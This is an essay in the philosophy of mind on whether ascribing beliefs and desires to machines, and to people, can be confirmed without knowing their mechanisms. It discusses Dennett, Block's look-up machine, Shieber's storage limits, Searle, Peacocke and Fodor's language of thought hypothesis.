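# Can it be true that a machine believes and desires things when nobody knows how it works?

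## The argument and its terms

Someone who plays against a chess computer soon starts to talk about it as an opponent. She says it pulled its knight back because it wants to protect its queen. She has never seen the program, and her explanation doesn't rely on knowing how it works, but it still helps her plan her next moves. She expects the machine to give up a pawn before it gives up its queen, and she plays accordingly.

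Her remark is an example of what philosophers call *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists other names for it, including commonsense psychology and belief-desire psychology. People apply it mainly to one another, and much of law and morality depends on it. They also apply it to animals, thermostats and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Philosophers disagree about whether such a remark can be literally true of a machine, and about what evidence would show that it is. According to one argument, nobody has such evidence yet, and the same reasoning leads to the same conclusion about people.

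### Terms

An *ascription* is a statement that some person or thing has a particular belief or desire. Beliefs and desires are *propositional attitudes*, which are states directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. Chalmers's example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the proposition that it is hot outside. One person may believe it, another may desire it, and a third may give it a probability of one half, and these states lead to quite different actions.

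A *mental representation* is an internal state or structure with a content, meaning that it stands for something or represents the world as being a certain way. A pattern in a neural network might represent Paris, just as the symbol "2" represents the number two, but not every pattern of activity in a system is a representation. A *tokening* is one occurrence of a representation in a system at a particular time. A chess player who thinks of her queen at noon and again an hour later has two tokenings of one representation.

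A tokening, or occurrence of a representation, is not by itself a belief or a desire. A chess program that searches ahead may represent thousands of positions in which its queen is gone before it makes a move. None of these representations is a belief that the queen is gone or a desire to lose it. The nearest human counterpart is supposition, which is taking something to be the case for the sake of reasoning. Chalmers concludes more generally that an observer needs to know not only which concepts are active in a system, but also which proposition they form and what attitude the system has to it.

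*Intentional realism* is the view that beliefs and desires exist, have contents, and cause behaviour in the ways folk psychology supposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* illustrates it with John, who goes to the store because he wants milk and believes the store sells it. If intentional realism is right, John has a state that is about milk, that is true or false depending on whether the store sells milk, and that helped cause him to go there. Fodor, a leading defender of the view, expected a mature psychology to posit states with contents and causal powers, but he did not insist that these would be the beliefs and desires of ordinary talk.

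### The argument in steps

1. An ascription is true only if internal states of the right kind produce the behaviour.
2. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system meets this condition.
3. Nobody knows how the device works.
4. So our ascriptions to the device are unconfirmed.
5. Nobody knows, in the relevant detail, how people work either.
6. So our ascriptions to people are unconfirmed too, and intentional realism is in doubt.

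Step 1 is the *mechanism condition*, where "mechanism" means the internal states and processes that produce a system's behaviour, described as information processing. The word "because" gives the condition much of its appeal. When the player says that the knight went back because the machine wants to protect its queen, she seems to name a cause, and if nothing in the machine corresponds to that desire, that cause does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the commitments of this reading of folk psychology "heavy-duty", since it posits inner items that have contents and bring about actions. On a "light-duty" reading, everyday ascriptions carry no such commitment, so step 1 loses its main support.

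Philosophers broadly support the condition, but their support is weak evidence for it and is looser than the argument needs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) repeats Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that most of his contemporaries in the philosophy of mind probably hold some form of representationalism, which places belief and desire inside the believer's head. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. That description also covers theories that explain them almost entirely by dispositions.

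The argument depends heavily on what "the right kind" means, which step 1 leaves open. A weak version of the condition requires only an internal state that carries information about the world and helps to produce behaviour. A thermostat meets this condition, and McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. Chalmers is more guarded. He thinks a thermostat plausibly represents the present temperature and has a target temperature as its goal, but perhaps has no attitudes in the ordinary sense. A strong version might require, as Fodor's representational theory of mind does, that beliefs and desires be internal tokenings of sentence-like representations. Some proposals fall between these, such as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets conditions for an internal state of a language model to count as a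 belief but leaves open whether any state meets them. Weakening the condition makes it easier to confirm that a machine satisfies it, which weakens the argument.

Step 2 assumes that different mechanisms can produce the same moves. *Confirmation* means evidence that makes a claim more probable, even if it doesn't settle whether the claim is true, so the inference from step 2 to step 4 needs some care. Suppose the sealed case holds one of three machines, each with a probability of one third. The first plays well because it has states of the right kind, the second plays equally well by some other process, and the third plays badly. A run of strong moves nearly rules out the third machine and raises the probability that the machine in the case has the right states from one third to about one half. It stays there however long the game goes on, because the first two machines would make the same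 moves.

The moves therefore confirm the ascription a little against the hypothesis that the machine plays badly, but they don't favour it over the hypothesis of a wrong mechanism that plays well. Step 4 is defensible only in this narrower sense. The figure of one half also came from the starting assumptions. A player with good reason to think that wrong mechanisms rarely play this well would be close to certain of the ascription after the same game.

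In the 1970s, philosophers worked on a version of this problem that concerned people rather than machines. As Chalmers recounts, Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis imagined a man called Karl, gave the interpreter every physical fact about him, and asked her to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. Step 2 concerns an interpreter who, like Davidson's, has only behaviour to go on. Step 3 adds that nobody can yet do better, at least for the device in question.

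Steps 5 and 6 depend on treating machines and people alike. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) uses the same requirement to support crediting machines with mental capacities. It argues that if a model's answers fit the hypothesis that it represents other people's beliefs, across a wide range of experiments, then it makes sense to credit the model with that capacity, provided that researchers would credit human participants on the same evidence. The argument here instead concludes that if behaviour is not enough evidence in the machine's case, it is not enough in the human's either. One could object that each person can also introspect, and that shared biology gives her some reason to extend what she finds to others. A defender of step 6 therefore has to add that introspection does not reveal the mechanism either.

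### Truth, warrant and usefulness

We can ask whether the player's remark is true, whether she has reason to think it true, and whether it helps her win. These are separate questions, but people debating machine minds often confuse them.

A claim can be true even if nobody has any reason to believe it. A locked safe holds a definite number of coins, and someone who guesses 212 may be right. If the mechanism condition holds, the truth of the player's remark about the sealed computer likewise depends on whether the computer has the right states, not on whether she knows it does. So steps 1 to 4 threaten her *warrant*, her reason for thinking the remark true. Concluding that the machine has no desires requires a further premise, such as evidence that its mechanism is of the wrong kind. Similarly, the fact that nobody has confirmed the right mechanism in people does not by itself establish eliminativism,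 the view that there are no beliefs or desires because folk psychology is a false theory.

Usefulness is a separate matter, and the chess computer has been its standard example for half a century. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. Taking the physical stance means working from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. Taking the design stance means working from its program and assuming that the parts do their jobs. Taking the intentional stance means asking which move would be most rational, given certain goals and information. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, judged that the best chess programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as rational.

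Dennett called doubts about whether the computer "really" has beliefs misplaced. His definition of an intentional system requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it explains and predicts its behaviour, and a player who speaks of the computer's "belief-analogues" gets the same predictions as one who speaks of its beliefs. This is a fair account of why such ascriptions are useful, but it doesn't answer the argument, because it sets aside the question of whether they are true.

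Mental fictionalists deny that talk of beliefs and desires is true. They hold that minds, as people ordinarily describe them, do not exist, but that pretending they do is enormously useful and perhaps indispensable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that pretending already involves having an attitude with a content, so the view seems to need the states it denies.

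A recent experiment tests whether ascribing beliefs to language models is useful, without testing whether the ascriptions are true. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 requests to a range of language models about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a given player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, lets an observer predict some of a model's answers from its others. The predictions are good for highly capable models, ranking the held-back answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and much less good for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for the capable models, but they don't address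 what belief is. They infer the number from outputs, so a defender of step 1 can accept the result and still ask whether any internal state corresponds to the number.

Usefulness may still be evidence of truth. Fodor was struck by how well folk psychology works in ordinary life. A stranger phones to invite him to lecture, he accepts and names a flight, and days later they meet at a distant airport. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that nobody would get wet feet if people could predict the weather as well as they predict each other. As with the three machines, this success is strong support for intentional realism only to the extent that people driven by something other than beliefs and desires would have been much harder to predict.

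McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, called it legitimate to ascribe a belief or desire to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He called the ascription useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He wrote that ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure, but most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely. If the mechanism condition is right, then the ascriptions people find most useful are also the least warranted.

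### Three kinds of ignorance

"Nobody knows how it works" may mean that nobody knows the machine's physical parts, that nobody knows its algorithm (the procedure that turns inputs into outputs), or that nobody knows what its internal states represent.

An engineer could know every chip and wire in the chess computer and still have no idea how the machine picks its moves. As McCarthy describes, computers come in layers. Transistors form logic gates, gates form a machine that obeys a set of instructions, and programs run on that machine. A complete wiring diagram describes only the lower layers and will not by itself explain the program.

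Now suppose she recovers the program and works out its procedure. Before each move the computer adds up a column of numbers, and one of them weighs heavily in the total. She now knows the algorithm, but not whether that number stands for danger to the queen, the count of enemy pieces nearby, or nothing a chess player would recognise. She needs to know this before she can say whether the computer moved the knight because it wanted to protect the queen. Chalmers draws a similar distinction within research that tries to explain AI systems by their internal workings. *Algorithmic* interpretability looks for the procedures a system carries out, and *representational* interpretability looks for what its internal states stand for.

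Language models are an extreme case. Their developers can inspect every numerical weight that training produced, but researchers still have to work to find out which algorithms those weights implement and what the resulting states represent. Even someone with a full program listing may be unable to learn what she wants to know from it. McCarthy pointed out that a program's state at a given moment is usually not directly observable, and that a simulation of the program in its environment might run a billion times too slowly to be useful. A programmer may find a fault sooner by asking what the machine falsely believes than by reading the code line by line.

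Only ignorance of the algorithm and the representations matters to the argument, because the mechanism condition concerns information processing. This also applies to humans. An anatomist could map every neuron in a brain without refuting step 5 if she could not say what procedure the neurons carry out or what their activity represents.

### Ways out

One can deny step 1 and hold that an ascription is true when it fits what a system does or is disposed to do, whatever its mechanism. One can deny step 2 and hold that sufficiently varied behaviour is enough to distinguish the right mechanisms from the wrong ones. One can deny step 3 for a particular machine by finding out how it works, though its mechanism may turn out to be the wrong one. One can deny step 5 by arguing that psychologists and neuroscientists already know enough about how people process information. Or one can accept the conclusion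 and keep ascribing beliefs and desires because it is useful, while evidence about mechanisms comes in.

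## Imagined machines that behave well and work the wrong way

One of the three machines that might have been in the player's sealed case played well by the wrong kind of process. The argument depends on such machines being possible, and on people agreeing, once they learn how one works, that it never had the beliefs and desires they ascribed to it. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine meant to persuade people of this second point, and by most accounts he succeeded.

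Block was defending *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. If he is right, two systems could behave alike in every situation they met or might have met, yet only one be intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being unusually clever.

### The test that Block revised

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block first repaired this test so that his counterexample would count against its best version. He thought human judges might reject an intelligent machine because its style was odd, or be fooled by a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in the 1960s by spotting words such as "father" and returning stock replies.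 Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

So Block removed the judge. He assumed, as a large concession to his opponents, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without using the notion of intelligence. He also required only a capacity to reply sensibly, because an intelligent person may be paralysed or choose to act stupid. The resulting definition of intelligence is the capacity to give sensible verbal replies to any series of verbal inputs, including anything the other party might have said but didn't.

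He offered no such repair for belief and desire, because he thought three older objections had already refuted behaviourist accounts of them:

- Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what a desire leads someone to do depends on his other mental states. A man who wants an ice cream cone won't reach for one if he takes it for a tube of axle grease, or if he would rather not owe anyone a favour.
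- Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors, some of whom feel pain and never show it, while others show it and never feel it.
- Paralysed people, and brains kept alive in vats, could have mental states without the usual dispositions to behave.

None of these objections refutes the revised definition of intelligence. A paralysed thinker still has the capacity to reply sensibly, even if she can't use it. And it is hard to see how something without intelligence could imitate intelligence perfectly. Block answered that last point with the look-up machine.

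### How the machine picks its replies

A person can type only so many words in an hour, so the number of different strings of sentences they could type in that time is finite, though enormous. In the thought experiment, a large team of programmers goes through all these strings and keeps each one that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep that party's personality consistent, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They then record the remaining strings on tape.

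The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types the second sentence of that string, B. The interrogator answers with C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

In a second version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree. They write one reply to each possible opening sentence, then one reply to each thing the interrogator might say next, and so on. Each input selects a branch, and the machine gives the reply stored there. In McDermott's (2013) example, from *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the interrogator types "Looks like rain" and the machine replies that its garden can use the rain.

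Both versions have the capacity that the revised definition calls intelligence, but Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun before the conversation began. Block concluded that being able to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and that how the replies are produced also matters.

Block compared the machine to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones looks like a genius until someone notices that he is copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. The moves are as good as before, but they are no longer evidence that Jones is good at chess. Block added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had written its tape, so it is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, regardless of who did the thinking beforehand.

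He also extended the example from conversation to behaviour in general. An intelligent creature could have eyes that send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such series are possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a movement for each. A robot with this list would act as a person would in every situation.

The example is less decisive about belief and desire. Block's argument is about intelligence, though he remarks in a footnote that the machine has no mental states at all. When the machine replies about its garden, nothing in it stands for a garden or for rain, so it is hard to see what could make it true that the machine wants its garden watered. But the machine keeps track of its place in the tree, and this place carries information about what the judge has typed and helps produce the next reply. That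 is enough for the weak version of the mechanism condition, which a thermostat also meets. McCarthy could have said that the machine believes the judge has just typed a remark about rain. So anyone who denies that the machine has any beliefs needs a stronger version of the condition.

### Why the Martians still count

Setting conditions on how a mind must work can look like prejudice against unfamiliar minds. Block answered this worry with a story about Martians who behave just as humans do. The two species trade, write for each other's journals and enjoy each other's films. Then their psychologists find that Martian minds work very differently from human ones, as though engineers had made different design choices for the two species. One engineer might build a machine that draws inferences directly from English sentences. Another might have the machine translate the English into an artificial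 logical language first, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules of inference. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this difference that the Martians were not intelligent.

He can say this because his condition only rules some mechanisms out. It says that intelligent behaviour can't come from at least one kind of processing, and it doesn't require any particular kind. (He was unsure what to say if people themselves turned out to be look-up machines, though he thought the idea absurd.)

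Step 1 requires internal states of the right kind, which suggests that an observer has to identify the mechanism before she can confirm that a machine believes or desires something. But if she only has to rule out the wrong kinds, she may be able to do so while knowing very little about how the machine works. For example, a person can be sure that a wristwatch doesn't run on steam without knowing what drives it.

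Her task would be manageable if there were a short list of wrong kinds, but Block doubted that they have anything interesting in common. He said the look-up machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, but admitted that he couldn't say what this richness is. He also described several devices that do a great deal of processing and suggested that they are arguably unintelligent too. One controls a robot by computing the path of every particle in one person's body. Another uses a complete theory of that person's psychology to predict what the person would do next.

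These cases are much less convincing than the look-up machine. A device that works step by step through a model of someone's psychology seems to have internal states that correspond to her beliefs and drive its behaviour. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, reports that Block himself came to think the suggestion went too far.

### The size of the list

Block himself raised the obvious objection that there are too many possible strings to store. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful, a figure Block called utterly arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. Each of the 100 places can then hold any of 10¹⁵ sentences, so the number of possible strings is 10¹⁵ to the power of 100, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

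The tree needs less room because it stores only one reply at each turn. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ complete conversations, far too many to store.

McDermott's estimate is much larger because the machine has to respond to whatever the judge types, not just single sentences of 20 words. He allows up to 500 characters a turn, mostly in common words, and gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs each time. For a conversation of 50 exchanges, he puts the whole tree at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. (Fifty turns with 10³⁶⁷ inputs each would give 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but the difference hardly matters here.) By comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. The Planck length is the scale below which physicists think the ordinary notion of distance stops applying.

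Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. The claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly is about a concept, so one coherent case of the capacity without intelligence refutes it. He compared this to a definition of life that turned out to cover paper clips, which one could reject without having a better definition. He added that the machine might even be physically possible, since its tapes could fit inside a human head if matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible.

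This is a good reply to a definition, but not everyone was offering one. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot read Turing as claiming only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his test thinks. A machine that exists only in other possible worlds is not a counterexample to that claim.

The mere logical possibility of such a machine also gives the chess player no reason to suspect her opponent. Her opponent's strong moves left the probability that it has the right states at about one half only because she had given the right and wrong mechanisms equal chances at the start. If the only wrong mechanism that could play so well is too large to exist, and she generously starts by giving it a one-in-a-million chance, then after the same moves the probability that the machine has the right states is above 99.999 per cent.

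Wrong mechanisms are a concern if someone could build them. Chess programs commonly play their first moves from a stored list and start calculating only when the list runs out. Block suggested that a machine could handle conversation in a similar way. If it only had to do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored, misreads things and rambles, it might combine a fairly small set of stored conversation trees with tricks like ELIZA's.

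McDermott doubts that tricks could shrink the list enough without turning into something more interesting. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An exhaustive tree needs a separate set of branches for every possible name. A smaller program uses one set of branches, stores the name and retrieves it when the judge asks. This program has an internal state that holds information for later use, which is a small step towards what the mechanism condition requires. The need to save space pushes a designer away from pure look-up and towards representation, although it doesn't guarantee that the program will have beliefs and desires.

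### What a short conversation rules out

Shieber, a computer scientist, grants that the look-up machine is logically possible, but argues that in this universe it could keep up a conversation for only a surprisingly short time.

Written English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. People speak at around 200 words a minute, so a conversation produces roughly 17 bits a second. After *t* seconds there are about 2 to the power 17*t* possible conversations, so each extra second multiplies the storage the machine needs by about 100,000. Shieber sets a generous upper limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits on the storage capacity of the universe. The list of possible conversations reaches that limit after about 670 bits of conversation, which is 140 words, or less than a minute. If the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the list would reach the limit after about four minutes.

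Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the limit further. With the universe's size estimated from its age, the machine lasts about 37 seconds, or about 27 after allowing for the time signals take to travel from distant storage. A store with a radius of one mile, holding a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds. He also disputes the suggestion about infinitely divisible matter, citing a principle from research on quantum gravity that a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

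A long conversation isn't enough, because a machine could have stored that exact conversation. The interrogator has to choose her questions unpredictably and run the test many times. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If many darts are thrown and three quarters land on red, a good part of the board is almost certainly red. Similarly, if a machine can handle no more than half of all possible tests, the chance that it replies sensibly in at least 75 per cent of *k* randomly chosen tests is less than *e* to the power −*k*/16. This limit is about one in 500 for 100 tests and about one in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

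Someone who only reads the transcript doesn't get this assurance, because she can't tell whether the questions were rehearsed. Anyone who judges a machine by a published demonstration has the same problem.

The calculation is a serious problem for step 2 if the step means that behaviour never tells an observer anything about mechanism. Here behaviour, together with a modest assumption about physics, excludes one of the wrong mechanisms. It doesn't pick out the right one. All Shieber has shown is that the machine must produce its replies by some process more compact than a list, and he says explicitly that some other argument against the test might succeed. (How much anyone can learn about a sealed device from outside is also the subject of several theorems.)

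The calculation also doesn't affect step 1. Dennett had already suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block answered, rightly, that this puts a condition on the internal processing and so accepts the doctrine he was defending. Someone who dismisses the look-up machine because it works by brute storage has agreed that how a machine works can matter, even if the condition is a mild one.

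### Does the fault lie in the mechanism?

In *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. On this view, which he traces to Wittgenstein, the processes inside may be chaotic as far as psychology is concerned.

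Block stipulates that the machine's replies are sensible, so the objection has to find the fault in something the typed words leave out. For example, a woman who says that her garden needs rain can usually also point to the garden or water it, and the typing machine can do neither. The objection is therefore attractive against the machine as Block first described it, but much less so against his robot, whose list also contains the pointing and the watering. A critic could count the robot's history as part of its behaviour, including how it came to use its words, but he would then be asking where the behaviour came from, which is close to what Block wanted people to ask.

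McDermott questions whether the machine is unintelligent. Suppose a program accurately models how a person thinks, leaving aside what her experience is like. It reads a sentence, consults its store of knowledge, replies, updates the store and waits for the next sentence. If researchers could write such a program, it would presumably have the person's beliefs.

The conversation lasts an hour and the possible inputs are finite, so an automatic procedure can rewrite the program. For each possible first sentence, it works out in advance what the program would reply and what its store of knowledge would then contain, and writes the result as a separate branch. It does the same for each possible second sentence, and so on. Every rewriting leaves the behaviour unchanged, and programmers use milder versions of these techniques to make ordinary software faster. The final program is in effect a look-up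 machine, a gigantic list of instructions to print a certain reply if the judge has typed certain sentences. McDermott asks at what point in the series the program stopped being intelligent.

It may not have stopped at any precise point. A man who loses one hair at a time still ends up bald. More importantly, the rewriting preserves behaviour but changes the processing, which Block thinks is what matters. As McDermott himself describes it, the original program stores an entry that gives the name of Aunt Bertha's husband as Herb, while the final list has only a huge number of branches on which the reply happens to be "Herb". Someone who thinks a belief is an internal state that helps cause behaviour can point to the missing entry. McDermott thinks nothing important is missing, because in this finite setting one could spell out the belief as an enormous list of dispositions to reply. But that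 assumes dispositions are enough, which step 1 denies.

His account of the table also contains a tension. He disqualifies any table that actors produce by playing out every conversation, because it would only relay their thoughts after a delay. But his own procedure works out how the model of Aunt Bertha would react to every possible sentence, which looks very much like running the model on each one. If running the model involves thinking, his table also relays earlier thoughts.

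McDermott is more persuasive about how hard it is to tell a trivial mechanism from a serious one. Almost no computer that runs a complicated program for an hour is ever in exactly the same state twice, so its possible histories form a branching tree like the look-up machine's. A diagram of which reply follows which inputs could describe either machine, and it leaves out how the machine gets from one state to the next. McDermott also warns against picturing a clerk inside the machine who looks up answers he doesn't understand, since we can't infer anything about the whole system from the clerk's lack of understanding. We can't dismiss a device as "just a look-up table" without knowing what happens between the input and the reply.

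### Robots and remote control

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the man returns good answers to questions written in Chinese without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

According to the "robot reply", the program would understand if it controlled a robot that could see and move. Searle answered by imagining the man inside the robot. Symbols reach him from a camera, and the symbols he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

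Searle returned to the robot when he answered a combined version of the objections. He conceded that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be reasonable to suppose that it had mental states, as long as nobody knew anything more about it. People would stop ascribing mental states to the robot and treat it as an ingenious dummy only if they learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. Searle's observers are warranted in their ascription until they discover the mechanism, whereas step 4 of the argument implies that they never were. Someone can therefore accept that the wrong mechanism would defeat an ascription and still reject the claim that an unknown mechanism does.

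It is also doubtful that discovering a formal program should have the effect Searle describes. Block thought that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, depending on whether the causal relations among their states mirror those among ours. If he is right, we need to know which program drives the robot and what its states represent, not just that it has a program.

Christopher Peacocke described a different case in *Sense and Content* (1983). A computer on Mars controls a human-looking body on Earth by radio. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical person would do after each possible history of stimulation. The body behaves just as a person would, but Peacocke took it to have no beliefs or desires.

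Peacocke's example combines remote control with a look-up list, and the body is mindless mainly because of the list. Distance by itself doesn't seem to matter. If a woman's own brain controlled her body by radio from another building, she would still want milk when her body walked to the shop. Because Peacocke's example depends on the list, it has the same problem of size as Block's.

Remote control without the list is easy to build. Block notes that a two-way radio gives sensible replies if there is a sensible person at the other end, and nobody credits the radio with those replies. The chess player's sealed computer could be receiving its moves from a grandmaster next door. The Turk, a famous eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton, had a human player hidden inside its cabinet. This kind of wrong mechanism is physically possible, and no sequence of moves would expose it. But it is an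 odd example of behaviour without beliefs and desires, because somebody did want to protect the queen, and spectators who attributed that desire to the Turk were wrong only about who had it.

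## Fodor's theory that beliefs and desires are internal tokenings

Block could point to a wrong mechanism, but he admitted that he couldn't say what a right one needs. Jerry Fodor had a detailed proposal. He held that to believe something is to have a symbol in the head that means it, and that a desire involves the same sort of symbol with different causes and effects. Thinking, in his view, consists of such symbols causing one another. If he was right, these symbols are what to look for inside the player's sealed case.

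The proposal combines three ideas, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* distinguishes. The first is the *representational theory of mind* in its narrow sense, which treats beliefs and desires as relations between a thinker and mental representations. The second is that mental processes are causal processes that operate on the syntax, or form, of these representations. The third is the *language of thought hypothesis*, which adds that the representations form a language, with sentences built out of reusable parts. Fodor presented the three as a package, which he also called the representational theory of mind.

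### The two claims

The first claim in Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987) is about what attitudes are. Take any organism *O*, any attitude *A* and any proposition *P*. According to the claim, there is a computational relation *R* and a mental representation *M* that meet two conditions:

- *M* means that *P*.
- *O* has attitude *A* towards *P* if and only if *O* bears *R* to *M*.

Suppose Ruth believes that it is raining. Then *O* is Ruth, *A* is believing, and *P* is the proposition that it is raining. *M* is a symbol in her head that means that it is raining, as the printed words "it is raining" do. *R* is the way her mind uses the symbol. Fodor describes this use as having the symbol in her "belief box", a term he takes from Stephen Schiffer. A symbol is in the belief box if it has the causes and effects that beliefs typically have. The box isn't a place in the brain. If Ruth hoped for rain,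 the same symbol would be in her hope box.

Read literally, this wording lets *R* differ from one belief to the next, so it wouldn't specify what all beliefs have in common. Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, gives a stricter version in which each attitude has its own relation. Every belief then involves the same relation, whoever holds it, and no desire or hope involves it.

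Fodor's second claim is that mental processes are causal sequences of tokenings of mental representations. When someone thinks "It's going to rain, so I'll go indoors", the tokening of a symbol that means it is going to rain causes the tokening of another that means she will go indoors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* also counts enduring states as tokenings, such as a long-standing belief that Abraham Lincoln was president.

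### Taking an umbrella

Ruth wants to stay dry, believes that it is raining, believes that an umbrella keeps her dry in the rain, and takes her umbrella. The theory could explain this as follows, with capitals standing for mental symbols. (Fodor thought that people think in an inner code, which need not resemble English.)

1. Ruth's desire box contains I STAY DRY. Her belief box has for years contained IF IT IS RAINING, THEN IF I TAKE MY UMBRELLA, I STAY DRY.
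2. She looks out of the window, and the sight of the wet street causes a tokening of IT IS RAINING in her belief box.
3. A process compares the two strings in the belief box. The new string matches the part of the old one between IF and THEN, so the process copies what follows THEN into the belief box. Ruth now believes that if she takes her umbrella, she will stay dry.
4. Another process compares the end of this new belief with the string in the desire box. Both are I STAY DRY, so the process copies I TAKE MY UMBRELLA into an intention box.
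5. The tokening in the intention box causes her to reach for the umbrella.

Which box a symbol is in matters as much as which symbol it is. If IT IS RAINING were in Ruth's desire box instead, because her garden was dry, step 3 wouldn't happen and she would leave the umbrella in the hall. The example is too simple, because Ruth may also believe that a taxi would keep her dry, and a full theory would have to explain how she chooses between the taxi and the umbrella.

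Fodor thinks common sense relies on a general principle. If someone wants *P*, believes that *P* won't happen unless *Q* does, and believes that she can bring about *Q*, then other things being equal she tries to bring about *Q*. The principle holds for any *P* and *Q*, but the same *P* has to appear in both the desire and the belief. The five steps check for this by matching strings. If Ruth wanted to stay dry and believed only that umbrellas keep people cool, she would have no reason to take one.

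Steps 3 and 4 depend only on the shapes of the strings, so they would run the same way if a nonsense word replaced every occurrence of IT IS RAINING. Yet if both of the strings step 3 starts from are true, so is the string it produces. Logicians have found rules of this kind that, within known limits, let us derive one sentence from others only if it follows from them. Fodor compares a symbol's syntax to the geometry of a key, which determines the locks it will open. A real computer uses electrical states in place of shapes, which is why he thought one could in principle make a mind out of almost anything.

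He considered this cognitive science's only major advance over eighteenth- and nineteenth-century theories. Associationists had explained trains of thought by laws of association. Rain might make Ruth think of umbrellas because she had often encountered the two together. But it might equally remind her of a song or an old holiday, and Fodor thought nobody had managed to explain reasoning by such links. His own theory explains how a series of thoughts, each causing the next, can also be a good argument.

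Fodor's theory doesn't explain where the symbols get their meanings. If IT IS RAINING meant that it was snowing, the five steps would run exactly as before. Fodor needed a separate theory of content, and in later work he took content to be information, a relation between the brain and the world. In *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, Brook and Stainton (1997) question whether computational processes can keep track of contents that consist in such a relation, though they don't claim to show that he failed.

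### The chess program and its queen

Dennett once heard a chess program's designer criticise a rival program by saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

According to Chandler, the philosopher Robert Cummins suggested how a program could come to play like this. Suppose it prefers to move its less valuable pieces first and also prefers aggressive moves. Early in the game, the less valuable pieces have few aggressive moves, so the queen tends to come out. Both preferences affect the choice of moves, but neither is about bringing the queen out early.

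Fodor accepted that the case refutes his first claim as it stands, because the program seems to have an attitude without the matching representation. He added that a representation can also occur without the matching attitude. When someone ties her shoes, her nervous system may search a representation of what she sees for traces of shoelace, but nobody would say that *she* believes or wants anything about those traces.

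Fodor thought the claim needed only a small repair. Chemists say that water is H₂O, although the water in the Charles River contains other things. They apply their theory directly to pure samples, which Fodor calls the *core cases*, and treat the river as a derivative case. The representational theory likewise has to be right only about its own core cases. But Fodor needed independent grounds for calling an awkward example derivative, just as chemists have independent grounds for calling the river impure.

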